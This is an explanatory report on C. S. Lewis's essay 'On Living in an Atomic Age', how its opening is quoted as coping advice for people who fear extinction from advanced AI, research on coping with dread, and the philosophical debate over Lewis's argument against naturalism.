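# C. S. Lewis's "On Living in an Atomic Age" as advice for living with AI risk

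## What Lewis wrote in 1948, and for whom

"On Living in an Atomic Age" is a short essay that the British writer C. S. Lewis published in 1948, three years after the United States dropped atomic bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Lewis told his readers not to let the bomb dominate their thoughts and to carry on with ordinary life. Some people who fear that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could kill everyone now quote the essay's opening three paragraphs as advice on how to live. These paragraphs make up about an eighth of the essay and usually circulate without the rest.

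In this report, "AI risk" means the possibility that advanced AI causes human extinction or a comparable permanent disaster. It excludes other problems people use the phrase for, such as biased hiring software and faulty driverless cars. AI risk in this sense is one kind of existential risk, a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's prospects. A war that killed a third of the world's people but left the rest able to rebuild would fall outside both definitions.

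Lewis (1898–1963) taught English literature at Oxford and was among the best-known defenders of Christianity in the English-speaking world. By 1948 he had written *The Screwtape Letters* and given a series of wartime talks on the BBC; the Narnia books came later. Time's 1947 profile, *Don v. Devil*, reports that he was busy tutoring some eighteen pupils, had given up broadcasting for the time being, and had no immediate plans for another popular book. He had also lived near violent death as a soldier in the First World War. Ligonier's *Lewis on Learning in War-Time* recounts that he left Oxford to enlist in June 1917 and was wounded in April 1918.

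The essay first appeared in a periodical called *Informed Reading*. In *Quotations and Allusions in C. S. Lewis's shorter writings* (2008), Arend Smilde, a Dutch translator of Lewis, cites the periodical's number 6, pages 78 to 84, and adds that details about the publication are hard to find. *The Complete Works of C. S. Lewis in Chronological Order* lists the same periodical and volume. The original readership therefore has to be inferred largely from the text. Lewis writes as if answering a letter and addresses his reader as "dear sir or madam". He assumes that the reader knows a little science and remembers air raids, but not that the reader shares his religion.

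Most later readers know the essay through Walter Hooper, who edited many of Lewis's posthumous collections and included it in *Present Concerns* (1986) with eighteen other pieces. Lewisiana's *C. S. Lewis's essays, short stories and other short prose writings* records a second reprint in *Compelling Reason* (1996). Web copies are less reliable. A blog post, *On Living Today* (2021), has "an age of chronic pain" where Lewis wrote "an age of syphilis". An adapted extract in the National Catholic Register, *C.S. Lewis' Advice for How to Live as a Christian*, has him telling readers to live by their own law, "not by fears", where he wrote "not by hers", meaning nature's.

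### The bomb in 1948

The nuclear arsenal of 1948 was small by later standards. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, counts 110 American warheads at the end of that year in its *Table of US Nuclear Warheads, 1945-2002*, up from 32 a year earlier. Other counts are nearer fifty. All were fission bombs for delivery by aircraft. No other country had nuclear weapons until the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949. The United States tested the first hydrogen bomb, a fusion weapon hundreds of times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb, in the Pacific in November 1952.

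A British reader in 1948 could therefore reasonably fear a war, perhaps some years off, in which an enemy with its own bombs destroyed London and several other cities, possibly killing millions. The weapons that existed could not have caused human extinction, and some informed people thought this was still true ten years later. By 1958 the United States had 9,822 warheads, by NRDC's count, many of them hydrogen bombs. That summer the novelist C. P. Snow, who had trained as a scientist, considered an all-out nuclear war in *Is Progress Possible?* (1958), a newspaper series by Snow, Lewis and colleagues. He did not believe that people had the means to destroy the human race. He guessed that at least two-thirds of the world's population would come through untouched, though he said this was only a guess. His view still gives some reason to doubt that the bomb of 1948 was an existential risk,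 unless one counts what people expected later bombs to do.

People still talked about the end of everything. Within three weeks of Hiroshima, The Spectator (1945) published a reader's letter under the heading *A Crisis of Civilisation*. Its writer compared the bomb's inventors to Ronald Ross, who discovered how mosquitoes carry malaria, and said they had shown the same persistence with the opposite result. Lewis had met the idea of total destruction well before 1948 and thought it far-fetched. In a poem about the bomb, published in The Spectator in December 1945, he dismissed the notion that this "puny gadget" would tear the Earth apart and end human troubles in one flash.

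People had other worries besides the bomb. A British article of 1947, *Comfort in Evil Days*, lists economic distress, failing food plans and a ruinous spell of weather among the causes of a general insecurity. The article warns against panic, as Lewis does, but it warns first against apathy, which it says would bring destruction sooner than "the explosion of numerous atom bombs". The opening of Lewis's essay has no warning against apathy. He was writing for people who he believed thought too much about the bomb, and he took their concern for granted.

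### The opening, step by step

Lewis begins *On Living in an Atomic Age* by complaining that "in one way" people think a great deal too much of the bomb. He imagines someone asking how to live in an atomic age, and replies that one should live as one would have lived in sixteenth-century London, when plague came almost every year, or in the Viking age, when raiders might land on any night and cut your throat. He adds that his readers already live in an age of cancer, syphilis, paralysis, air raids, railway accidents and motor accidents. These examples cover disease, accident and deliberate attack, and in each case people had to get on with things without knowing whether their own turn would come.

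In the second paragraph, Lewis explains the comparison. He says readers should not exaggerate the novelty of their situation, because they and everyone they love "were already sentenced to death" before the bomb was invented, and many of them were going to die unpleasantly. He even finds them better off than earlier generations, who had no anaesthetics. In his view, the bomb adds only "one more chance" of dying early and in pain, when people already faced plenty of others and were certain to die anyway. He calls it ridiculous to go about "whimpering and drawing long faces" over this addition.

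Lewis doesn't tell the reader what to do until the third paragraph. The first action is "to pull ourselves together". If the bomb is going to destroy us all, he says, we should be doing "sensible and human things" when it comes: praying, working, teaching, reading, listening to music, bathing the children, playing tennis, and talking with friends over a pint and a game of darts. The list mixes duties with pleasures. Several items were part of Lewis's own week as a tutor and churchgoer, and one, bathing the children, is a chore that somebody has to do whatever the news. He contrasts these activities with being "huddled together like frightened sheep and thinking about bombs".

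He ends by saying that bombs may break our bodies, as a microbe can, but "need not dominate our minds". A person can't control whether a bomb falls on her street, but she has at least some control over how much of her day she spends thinking about it. Mere Inkling's *C.S. Lewis & Iran's Nuclear Program*, a post on a blog about Lewis, calls this part of the essay stoic, and the ancient Stoics did teach people to separate what they can control from what they can't.

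It helps to judge the essay's factual claims separately from its advice, since either could be wrong without the other. Lewis opens with three factual claims: everyone dies, many people were going to die badly anyway, and the bomb adds another way to die early. Nobody in 1948 could dispute the first two. The third is also true, but Lewis does not say how large the added chance is, and his comparisons to the plague and Viking raids would not answer a reader who thought it very large. He also makes a psychological claim, that people can keep a danger from taking over their thoughts.

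The advice is to stop whimpering, do ordinary worthwhile things, and keep the bomb from controlling one's attention. Lewis's argument from the facts to this advice relies on an unstated premise, something like the claim that fear should match what a new danger adds to the old ones. A reader can reject that premise and still accept the advice. She might believe that the bomb had doubled her chance of dying young and still think an evening of darts was better than an evening of dread. The advice could also be wrong even if the facts were right, for instance if thinking about bombs was the way to prevent their use. Lewis neither recommends nor forbids that kind of thinking in the opening. He ridicules huddling, and although his list of activities includes no politics or civil defence, he offers it as a set of examples.

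### What comes after the opening

Lewis calls all of this "the first point to be made", then imagines a reader objecting that people are not troubled by death, since the chance of that is old. The new thing is that the bomb may "finally and totally destroy civilization itself". Lewis says this brings them much nearer to the real point, and he spends the rest of the essay answering it. He argues that the universe will run down and end all life with or without bombs, so the question that matters is whether nature is all there is. He then argues against naturalism, the view that nothing exists beyond nature as the sciences study it, and concludes that human beings come from somewhere outside nature and should not put survival first, even the survival of the species. A reader who knows only the opening will miss the end of civilization and, apart from the word "praying", God, though Lewis thought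 both belonged to the subject and gave them most of the essay.

### The same advice before and after

Lewis had given much the same advice as the essay's opening nine years earlier, when he preached at the university church in Oxford on 22 October 1939, seven weeks into the Second World War. People at Oxford had already been asking for some time whether to go on studying. Heck (2024), in *C.S. Lewis and "Learning in Wartime"*, reports that Helen Darbishire, an English tutor at Somerville College, had asked the college's council in 1938 to find out whether university education would continue in an international emergency. The question was more personal for the undergraduates listening to Lewis, who wondered why they should read literature or mathematics when the country was at war.

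In *Learning in War-Time*, Lewis replaced their question with a bigger one. If every person is moving towards heaven or hell, as Christians believe, how can anyone spend any of their short life on comparative trivialities such as art or biology? He argued that if learning can survive that question, it can survive a European war, and that people who think otherwise, himself included, are swayed by their nerves. The war "creates no absolutely new situation", but only makes the permanent one harder to ignore. The 1948 argument has the same structure, with the certainty of death in place of heaven and hell.

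The sermon also lists people who carried on with human pursuits in bad circumstances. They work out theorems in besieged cities, make jokes on scaffolds, discuss a new poem on the way to the walls of Quebec and comb their hair at Thermopylae. Smilde traces these to Archimedes, who died when the Romans took Syracuse; probably to Thomas More, who joked with the officer taking him to his execution; to General Wolfe, said to have recited Gray's "Elegy" the night before his last battle; and to the Spartans who faced the Persian army. Wolfe and the Spartans did not ignore the danger, since they went on to fight, and this bears on how to read the later list of baths and darts.

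Part of the sermon is close to a rule for living. The Marginalian (2022) quotes Lewis telling listeners never to "commit your virtue or your happiness to the future", in peace or in war, and to hold long-term plans somewhat lightly, because the present is the only time in which anyone can do a duty. He evidently still stood by the sermon after writing the 1948 essay, since he chose it for his collection *Transposition and other Addresses* (1949). The 1945 poem came between the sermon and the essay, and it already uses the essay's method on a small scale. Lewis says in The Spectator that hurt and death were certain before the bomb, and he lists older ways to die: cold, fire, suffocation, cancer and the Ogpu, the Soviet secret police.

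Lewis took a different tone in his fiction, where he imagined a weapon that could kill everyone and warned against it. In *The Magician's Nephew*, the 1955 Narnia book, a queen destroys every other living thing on her world by speaking a secret word. Near the end, in a passage that Mere Inkling quotes, the lion Aslan tells two English children that someone of their own race may find a secret as evil, and adds, "Let your world beware."

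Lewis returned to the real bomb in July 1958, in his contribution to *Is Progress Possible?*, which the Observer ran a week after Snow's. He agreed with Snow that the hydrogen bomb, by then six years old, would probably not kill everyone. "But suppose it did?" he asked, and replied that as a Christian he took it for granted that history would end some day. He said he was more concerned about the effect the bomb was already having. He kept meeting young people who made it a reason for "poisoning every pleasure and evading every duty in the present". He asked whether they didn't know that all men die, bomb or no bomb, and many of them horribly, and said there was no good in "moping and sulking".

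This repeats the opening's argument nearly unchanged ten years later, despite a weapon hundreds of times as strong. It mentions duty more explicitly, though, which rules out reading Lewis as telling people to relax. He also suggested in the same article that germ warfare might end humanity even if bombs did not. He spent most of the article on a danger he thought more pressing: that people in desperate need, including those who dreaded war, would submit to a government of experts who promised relief.

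## The case for the opening as advice for anyone worried about AI

Lewis used much the same argument about a European war, the atomic bomb and the hydrogen bomb, and later readers have applied it to dangers he didn't know about. In March 2020, as Covid-19 spread, The Gospel Coalition, an American evangelical organisation, published the opening with the instruction "Just replace 'atomic bomb' with 'coronavirus.'" A week later the editors clarified that Lewis's words did not map perfectly onto the pandemic and were "misapplied if taken to mean that COVID-19 is no big deal". The two dangers differ in that a game of darts in a pub could spread the virus but did not make an atomic bomb more likely to fall.

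On 18 March, Wise (2020) quoted the same paragraphs on the forum of effective altruism, a movement that tries to find and do what helps others most. Her post, *Finding equilibrium in a difficult time*, was for people who were not ill but were finding isolation hard. Most of her advice is practical, such as sleeping, eating properly, keeping a routine and reading less news. She quoted Lewis because she found it "kind of comforting" that other people had been through similar events. She added, as Lewis had not, that "we do have agency", and suggested explaining the danger to employers and family, joining mutual aid groups, helping to make protective equipment and staying at home.

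Other readers have connected the passage with war and climate change. In an episode listed among Premier Unbelievable's *All atomic articles*, the hosts of a podcast on Lewis applied the essay to the war in Ukraine as well as to Covid. An abridged version of the passage, without the Vikings, appeared on the psychiatrist Scott Alexander's blog, Astral Codex Ten, on 13 October 2021, according to the entry for *atomic bomb* in an index of its archive. The post collected readers' comments on whether to have children despite climate change. One reader had called climate change a neat excuse for people who didn't want children anyway. In the part reproduced by the Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2021), Alexander replied that many young people sincerely believe the world is doomed, and that this would be a good reason not to have children. Lewis instead tells such people to carry on even if they are right.

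### The passage in discussions of AI

At least five writers, two of them co-authors of a book, have applied the opening to AI without relying on Lewis's religion. One posted the whole essay on LessWrong, the central forum of the rationalist community, many of whose members have long worried about AI risk. In a note at the top, edited after comments came in, the poster disagrees with "the supernaturalism towards the end" but calls the first three paragraphs "incredibly prescient and helpful for many people worried about AI today". The opening can evidently persuade people who think the rest of the essay is nonsense. One commenter, who went through the essay step by step, called Lewis's first step, that death in a nuclear war is not so different in kind from death by disease or ordinary war, "completely valid and important", but got harsher as Lewis got nearer to God and ended with the word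 "insane".

A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum offered the passage to someone frightened of AI by recommending Wise's post about Covid. The commenter thought Wise's advice applied just as easily to AI, but noted that more than 99% of people had survived the pandemic. This is a major concession, because the frightened person had in mind a disaster that might leave no survivors.

Sarah, who writes the Substack newsletter Longer Ramblings, uses Lewis differently in *A defence of slowness at the end of the world*. She describes living in both a fast world, where AI will transform or end everything within a few years, and a slow one, where time is indefinite and she can let the odd day slip by. She thinks people trying to reduce AI risk should work in the fast world but live in the slow one. If a friend gets engaged, she wants to look forward with them to decades of marriage, because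 she thinks this is part of being happy for them. She also worries that living in the fast world makes people pity everyone else, as if commuters and joggers were swimmers who couldn't see a tsunami coming. She reads Lewis as endorsing the slow world, though she admits she is projecting a "slightly flimsy thesis" onto him.

The projection does go too far in one respect. Sarah calls her slow world a form of denial and says of her friends' long futures, "I want to delude myself as thoroughly as I can." Her approach depends on not thinking about the facts most of the time. Lewis wanted his readers to remember that they were going to die, and he meant his advice to work for people who keep the facts in mind.

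The most prominent use of the opening is in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025). Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Nate Soares, its president, argue that superhuman AI built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. In the last chapter they ask readers to write to their representatives, vote, march and talk about the danger. They then write, "And once you have done all you can do? Live life well," and quote Lewis. They read him as saying that the situation is terrible, that cowering won't help, and that "you also need to live your life". They don't think he was telling people that the bomb was unreal or that they should bend their beliefs to suit their fear.

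They cut the passage heavily, keeping the plague, the Vikings and the list of human things. They leave out Lewis's complaint that people think too much about the bomb, the whole paragraph in which he says that everyone was already under sentence of death, and his scorn for whimpering. This keeps the advice but removes his main reason for it. The cuts suit their book, because they think people pay far too little attention to AI. They also suggest that the advice doesn't need the claim that the new danger is nothing very new.

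These five writers all published in or near two small, overlapping communities. Some Christian writers have also applied the essay to AI. Together they are too few to call the passage widely quoted in discussions of AI, although the book brought it to readers who never visit the forums.

### The argument without religion

The secular case starts from the harm dread does. A person who spends an hour a day for ten years dreading AI loses about 3,650 hours, or more than seven months of waking life, whether or not the disaster comes. Some people suffer much more. One commenter on LessWrong described nearly a year of burnout and weeping at night after reading, at 21, an essay predicting that AI would kill everyone. Dread also does nothing by itself to prevent a disaster. Worry can push people to act, and then it may be worthwhile, but lying awake for another hour after writing to one's representative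 doesn't make the letter more effective.

The next step in the argument comes from Lewis. Everyone who ever enjoyed a concert was going to die, and most of them knew it. If death in fifty years doesn't spoil the music, it is hard to see why death in five years should. Dying early means fewer concerts, which is a serious loss, but it doesn't make tonight's concert any worse. The same goes for friendship, a good book and bathing a child, who needs the bath tonight whatever happens in 2035. The argument assumes only that some things are worth doing for their own sake, and most people already act as if this were true. It doesn't require God or an afterlife.

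The argument is weaker for things people do mainly for later results, such as saving for old age or spending eight years training as a surgeon. *AI: Practical Advice for the Worried* (Mowshowitz, 2023) has more to offer here. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter largely about AI, also tells readers to go on living a normal life, but he argues from uncertainty, since he finds both catastrophe and a fairly conventional future plausible. Saving for retirement, building a career and having children keep their value across many of these futures. People who run up large debts because they expect the world to end will be in serious trouble if it doesn't end when they expected. A normal life also keeps people healthy, solvent and in touch with others, so that they can help if a chance comes.

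Lewis and Mowshowitz would often recommend the same everyday activities, but only Mowshowitz's reasons depend on the odds of catastrophe. Suppose someone puts the chance of an AI catastrophe before she retires at 10%. Mowshowitz's argument gives her a strong reason to pay into a pension, because by her estimate there is a 90% chance she will need it. If she raises her estimate to 95%, that reason becomes much weaker. Lewis's reason for playing tennis is equally good at either estimate, because it starts from the fact that she was going to die anyway. His argument is sturdier but narrower, since it can help her decide how to spend an evening but offers little guidance about the pension.

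Yudkowsky and Soares, whose estimates are near the top of the range, describe how much their beliefs have changed their daily lives in *What does it do to your daily life to believe all of this?*, a page on their book's website. They say they don't pay into 401(k)s, the standard American retirement accounts, but would be financially fine in old age regardless. They reject the suggestion that they should take out thirty-year loans and never repay them, because they would have to lie to the bank. Their beliefs also changed their working lives, and Soares left the technology industry in 2014 for a third of his previous salary. They still tell readers not to give up on "fully living the life that you have".

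### Whether such advice helps

Nobody appears to have tested whether reading Lewis's passage makes worried people feel better. The nearest evidence comes from research on how people cope with distress by acting on its cause, changing how they see it or regulating the feeling. Lewis's advice combines several of these methods, and the evidence is stronger for some than for others.

The best-supported part of Lewis's advice is his list of things to do. The evidence comes from behavioural activation, a treatment for depression in which a therapist helps patients notice which activities lift or lower their mood, plan more of the ones they value, and do them as planned without waiting to feel like it. Ekers and colleagues (2014), in *Behavioural Activation for Depression*, pooled 26 randomised trials with 1,524 participants. Treated patients ended with symptoms 0.74 standard deviations lower than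 controls, so the average treated patient did better than roughly three-quarters of the control group. Most of the trials were of low quality and had short follow-ups. A stronger trial, by Richards and colleagues (2016) in The Lancet, randomly assigned 440 depressed adults in England to behavioural activation or to cognitive behavioural therapy, which also works on patients' beliefs. A year later, the two treatments had worked about equally well, with both groups averaging 8.4 on a 27-point scale of depressive symptoms.

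These trials are encouraging for Lewis's advice to keep doing ordinary things, but they fall well short of testing it. The patients had depression rather than fear of a disaster that might really happen, and a trained person followed up on their plans over a course of sessions, while a reader of the essay gets only a paragraph. The trials make it plausible that a worried person who fills the week with things she values will feel better, but they don't show how many people would fill their week that way after reading Lewis.

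Lewis also wants people to stop "thinking about bombs", but psychologists have found that trying to suppress a thought can make it more frequent later. In *Paradoxical Effects of Thought Suppression*, Wegner and colleagues (1987) asked students to say their thoughts aloud for five minutes while trying not to think of a white bear, and to ring a bell whenever they failed. The students rang it repeatedly. When they were then invited to think of the bear, they did so more often than students who had been allowed to from the start. In a second experiment, some students were told to think of a red Volkswagen instead, and the rebound was smaller. If this carries over to fear, "don't think about AI" is poor advice on its own, but better when people are also given something else to do, as when Lewis suggests a game of tennis.

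More recent findings are more favourable to plain suppression. In *Improving mental health by training the suppression of unwanted thoughts*, Mamat and Anderson (2023) trained 120 adults from 16 countries online for three days during the pandemic. Some practised blocking thoughts about events they feared, and others practised on neutral ones. The suppressed fears did not rebound, and people remembered them less vividly and found them less upsetting. The most anxious participants gained the most. However, participants had three days of guided practice, which is very different from just being told to pull oneself together.

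That phrase is the part of the opening most likely to backfire, if readers take it to mean hiding or fighting the feeling. Campbell-Sills and colleagues (2006) told half of a group of 60 people with anxiety or mood disorders to suppress their emotions and half to accept them, then showed them all a distressing film. Both groups were about equally upset during the film, but heart rates fell in the acceptance group and rose in the suppression group. The acceptance group also recovered better afterwards. Yudkowsky and Soares's paraphrase, which begins by granting that the situation is terrible, is closer to acceptance than Lewis's mockery of long faces.

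Limiting the news may be easier than controlling one's thoughts. Holman, Garfin and Silver (2014) surveyed 4,675 American adults after the Boston Marathon bombing. People who had followed six or more hours of coverage a day in the following week reported more acute stress than people who had been at or near the bombing. Distressed people may seek out more coverage, so the study can't show that the news caused all of the stress. In line with this finding, Spencer Greenberg, founder of the website Clearer Thinking, suggests in *Advice for Living in A World Being Changed by AI* (2026) following a few reliable sources on AI and skipping the rest, to avoid "anxiety spirals". He also suggests that people concerned about AI give money or time to non-profits working on its dangers.

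#### Fears of other large disasters

The closest historical parallel is fear of nuclear war in the 1980s, but researchers then put more effort into measuring the fear than testing ways to live with it. Fiske (1987), in *People's Reactions to Nuclear War*, reviewed surveys of American adults and concluded that the typical citizen thought such a war would be terrible, seldom worried about it and did nothing about it. People like Lewis's frightened sheep were a minority, but the fear may matter a good deal for them. Poikolainen and colleagues (2004) followed Finnish high-school students for five years from the early 1990s, and those who had often feared nuclear war at the start had about twice the odds of a common mental disorder, such as depression, at the end. An anxious temperament could have caused both the fear and the later illness, so calming the fear might not have prevented the illness.

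Research on climate worry is more useful, because it compares ways of coping. Hickman and colleagues (2021) surveyed 10,000 people aged 16 to 25 in ten countries. They found that 59% were very or extremely worried about climate change, more than 45% said their feelings about it harmed their daily lives, and 56% agreed that humanity is doomed. In *How do children cope with global climate change?*, Ojala (2012) questioned 293 Swedish twelve-year-olds. Children who coped mainly by trying to solve the problem did more for the environment but felt worse. Children who found meaning and grounds for hope in the situation felt better and were more engaged. Those who played down climate change were less engaged.

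Lewis's opening contains something of both the second and the third approach. A reader may take from it that life is worth living well under threat, or that the threat is nothing to make a fuss about. If Ojala's pattern holds for adults and AI, the first lesson is a much better one. Schwartz and colleagues (2022), in *Climate change anxiety and mental health*, give some reason to add Wise's list of actions to Lewis's list of pleasures. Among 284 students, they found that climate anxiety was associated with symptoms of depression, but less so among those who took part in collective action such as campaigning. The association was no weaker among those who took individual action such as recycling. Both studies surveyed people at a single point in time, after they had chosen their own ways of coping, so neither can show that a child or student who switched would feel better.

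There is even less evidence about fear of AI itself. In *Existential anxiety about artificial intelligence (AI)*, Alkhalifah and colleagues (2024) surveyed 300 people and reported that 96% had a fear of death connected with AI and 93% had anxiety about meaninglessness. The questions probably inflated these figures, since surveys of the general public find much less dread. The study also did not compare ways of coping. There is no well-known controlled trial of a treatment for fear of AI risk, so for now a person who takes up Lewis's advice is relying on what has helped people with other troubles.

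## The case that the advice depends on Lewis's religion

The secular case for the opening assumes that music, friendship and a child's bath are worth something in themselves. Lewis thought that people who believe only in nature have no right to assume this, so he spends the rest of the essay on whether nature is all there is. If it is, the bomb can only bring forward an end that was coming anyway.

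Lewis sees three possible responses for someone who believes this. The first is suicide, which he mentions only briefly. The second is to have as good a time as possible. The third is to defy the universe by living according to human values even though the universe has none: "Let it be merciless, I will have mercy." He thinks most materialists alternate uneasily between pleasure and defiance, and that defiance is "incomparably the better".

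Lewis says pleasure fails because a naturalist who keeps her beliefs in mind can enjoy only the coarsest kinds. She can't be seriously in love while she remembers that the other person's beauty is an accidental pattern of atoms and that her own response comes from her genes, or take music seriously while she remembers that its "air of significance is a pure illusion". This is awkward for anyone who wants to use only the essay's opening, because listening to music and chatting with friends are on Lewis's list of things to be doing when the bomb comes. By his account, a naturalist can fully enjoy them only while she forgets what she believes.

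Defiance has a different problem. A person who calls the universe merciless is judging it by a standard of mercy. If nature is all there is, nature produced that standard too, and it is only how our species feels when its brains are in certain states. Lewis calls it "tainted at the source", so the defiant person has no valid standard for judging the universe.

### The argument in steps

Lewis runs together an argument about values and an argument about reason. The one about values goes roughly like this:

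1. If nature is all there is, blind physical causes produced all our standards of good and bad.
2. Standards that blind causes produced are meaningless.
3. So if nature is all there is, our standards are meaningless, and we can't use them to judge the universe or to find real worth in anything.

A sufficiently bleak naturalist could accept all of this and remain a naturalist. To show that naturalism is false, Lewis needs the argument about reason:

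1. If nature is all there is, every belief results wholly from irrational causes.
2. Nobody has grounds to trust a belief that results wholly from irrational causes.
3. So if nature is all there is, nobody has grounds to trust any belief, including the scientific ones that lead people to naturalism.
4. But we do know things by reasoning.
5. So nature is not all there is, and our minds come from outside it.

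Lewis also points out that people find death and the passing of time dreadful, whereas a fish feels at home in water. He takes our discomfort as a sign that we come from somewhere else. This adds little, because natural selection could easily produce a restless animal. An ancestor who felt entirely at home might not have stored food for the winter.

Even if the argument about reason works, it doesn't show that Christianity is true. Something outside nature could be an impersonal mind, or a set of moral truths that nobody made. Lewis knew this, and said in a 1946 paper that there was no need to bring in Christianity at this stage. In the 1948 essay he introduces God as the common Creator of nature and human beings, and says that nature is much easier to live with if we think of her as our sister rather than our mother. That may be true, but it is a reason to hope for a Creator rather than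 evidence that one exists.

### Anscombe's criticism

Lewis had argued about reason at greater length in *Miracles*, published in May 1947. On 2 February 1948 Elizabeth Anscombe, a 28-year-old philosopher, read a paper criticizing his argument at the Socratic Club, an Oxford debating society of which Lewis was president. She was a devout Catholic with no sympathy for naturalism, and she objected only to the way Lewis attacked it. Wayfarer, a contributor to an online philosophy forum who sides with Lewis, quotes her saying that she saw no "sufficiently good reason" for maintaining the naturalist view of human thought.

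In *Miracles*, Lewis compares two explanations of why a man thinks a dog is dangerous. In the first, the man has often seen the dog muzzled and has noticed that messengers avoid the house. In the second, a black dog bit him in childhood and he has feared black dogs ever since. The second explanation discredits his belief. Lewis concludes that people rightly ignore any belief that they can fully explain by irrational causes, and that naturalism would explain every belief in this way.

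Anscombe replied that Lewis had confused irrational causes with non-rational ones. Her examples of irrational causes, in the passage Wayfarer quotes, include passion, self-interest and stubborn loyalty to a party. We distrust beliefs with these causes because we know they often lead people astray. The firing of a nerve cell is non-rational, meaning neither reasonable nor unreasonable. Learning that nerve cells fired while a mathematician worked out a proof gives us no reason to doubt the proof. If "irrational" in Lewis's argument means "non-rational", the first premise may be true but the second is unsupported. If it means "prejudiced or deluded", the second is plausible but naturalists have no reason to accept the first.

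The 1948 essay is open to the same criticism, since Lewis says in it that if naturalism is true, our thoughts come about "by irrational causation". It isn't clear whether he wrote it before or after he heard Anscombe's paper. Accounts differ on how he took the debate. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gertrude Elizabeth Margaret Anscombe*, some acquaintances reported that her criticism crushed him.

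Lewis accepted at least part of the criticism. *What Lewis Really Did to Miracles* (Smilde, 2011) compared the two versions of the chapter and found that for the 1960 edition Lewis kept the first six paragraphs, replaced the other ten with twenty-five new ones and removed the word "irrational" altogether. He also changed the title from "The Self-Contradiction of the Naturalist" to the milder "The Cardinal Difficulty of Naturalism".

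The new version depends on two meanings of "because". The word introduces a cause in "the pavement is wet because it rained", and a ground, or reason for believing something, in "it must have rained, because the pavement is wet". Lewis argued that a person knows something by reasoning only if the ground makes a difference to what she believes. If a chain of physical causes already fully accounts for her belief, the ground seems to make no difference. The argument no longer requires nature to be deluded, only that something we know exists is not part of nature. Smilde reports that Anscombe thought the revision a real improvement, but she said in 1981 that Lewis had still not explained how the grounds for a belief connect with someone's coming to hold it.

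Naturalists have a reply to this version too. An essay from Pints with Jack (2023), a podcast about Lewis, discusses the philosopher David Kyle Johnson's view that a person's reason for a belief and the brain event that causes it can be the same thing. On this view the reason produces the belief through the brain, much as a pocket calculator shows 12 both because seven and five make twelve and because current flowed through certain circuits. The essay defends Lewis by answering that it is not self-evident that such cases are real exceptions to his rule. A defender could add that an engineer who understood arithmetic built the calculator, whereas on the naturalist's account nobody built the brain.

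The usual answer is that natural selection did the engineer's job, since animals that misjudged a leopard's position left fewer young. Lewis had already replied in *Miracles* that we know about natural selection only by reasoning, so we can't use it to prove that reasoning is reliable. This is correct, but Lewis also had to reason his way to a source outside nature. He admitted that anyone who argues for or against reason takes it for granted. Selection can still explain why reasoning is reliable, although it explains our judgement about leopards better than our judgement about metaphysics.

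Lewis's argument therefore fails as stated in the 1948 essay. The later version is better, but philosophers still disagree about it, so a reader worried about AI shouldn't treat it as proved or refuted.

### Value without anything beyond nature

The debate with Anscombe was about reason and did not address the argument about values, but her distinction helps here too. Atoms have no morals, so they are neither cruel nor corrupt. We would have reason to distrust our idea of honesty if a swindler had invented it, but an origin in atoms gives us no such reason. Doctors' standards of health come from facts about living bodies, and doctors still use them to say that a body is ill.

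The LessWrong commenter who went through the essay step by step made a related objection, sarcastically summing up Lewis's reasoning as the idea that once you describe something as "just or only something else" it obviously has no real value. Lewis does rely heavily on such words, as in love being "only a sort of psychic phosphorescence" and minds being "merely" atoms in skulls. Without "only" and "merely", the claim is that love involves genes and brains, which a Christian can accept too. A Christian and an atheist at a concert both know that the music reaches them as vibrations in the air, and neither seems to enjoy it less for knowing. If Lewis were right about pleasure, people who study the brain's response to music should find concerts hard to enjoy, and there is no obvious sign that they do.

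Lewis's prediction that everything will end in nothing needs a separate answer. The American philosopher Thomas Nagel, an atheist, gave one in his 1971 essay "The Absurd", which appears in *Mortal Questions* (2012). Nagel responds to the common claim that nothing we do now will matter in a million years. If mattering now isn't enough, he argues, it is hard to see how mattering in a million years would help. Suppose a child is happy in the bath tonight. If her happiness matters tonight, the far future can't change that, and if it doesn't, making it last forever wouldn't make it matter.

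Nagel does think that life is absurd, but for another reason. People take their lives seriously, yet they can always step back and doubt whatever they take seriously. They can doubt the glory of God in the same way, he says, so a religious purpose is no safer from doubt than any other. He advises living with the absurdity ironically, without heroism or despair. A critic could object that if nothing matters, irony is no better than despair. But Nagel isn't telling people to stop caring about things in daily life, and for people who still care, irony is plainly more comfortable than despair.

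Bertrand Russell, a British philosopher and unbeliever, is a good example of Lewis's third response, although Lewis doesn't name him. In *A Free Man's Worship*, Russell (1903) took it as nearly certain that everything people have achieved will be buried under "a universe in ruins", and asked how they could keep their ideals in such a world. He began with defiance but moved beyond it. Indignation, he wrote, "is still a bondage", because it keeps our thoughts on an evil world. Lewis says much the same about bombs. Russell's remedy was to stop demanding personal goods that time will take away, to contemplate beautiful things, and to be kind to others in the short time anyone can help them.

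Lewis would ask where Russell got his ideals. Russell's 1903 essay treated them as if they were independent of the facts of nature, and in 1929 he said that the essay depended on a "more platonic" view than he now held. Lewis's objection has some force, because the best-known statement of defiance did rely on a standard outside nature. But that standard wasn't God, and Russell's advice to be kind is no worse without such a standard. Philosophers still disagree about whether moral standards can bind people who don't care about them unless something beyond nature backs them up, but people can enjoy ordinary pleasures such as a game of darts without settling that question.

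### What the advice needs

The practical advice stands whether or not Lewis's argument succeeds. It requires only that some activities be worth doing for their own sake. If the argument fails, Lewis has no other ground for saying that a naturalist can't believe in such activities. If it succeeds, naturalism is false and the activities are worth doing after all. The only people the advice won't help much are those who agree with Lewis that naturalism empties life of value but still believe in naturalism, and no doubt some people do.

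Lewis's religion does affect the comfort he can offer. He believed that people outlive their bodies, so to him the death of everyone on Earth would not be the end of anyone. A secular reader can follow his advice about how to spend the evening, but she faces the possible loss of everyone she loves without that hope. Lewis doesn't mention an afterlife in the opening, which is probably one reason it appeals to people who don't believe in one.

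*Is AI animation really harmless fun?*, an article by a pastor in London's Docklands for the Christian magazine Seen & Unseen, uses Lewis's whole essay, including its religious conclusion. He wrote it after the spring 2025 craze for using ChatGPT to turn photographs into pictures in the style of the Japanese film studio Ghibli. He asks what state we will be in if artificial general intelligence (AGI) comes, and adds a fourth response to Lewis's three: "Ghibli-fy", or distract ourselves with AI trinkets. He thinks none of the four satisfies us, because we are made for something outside nature.

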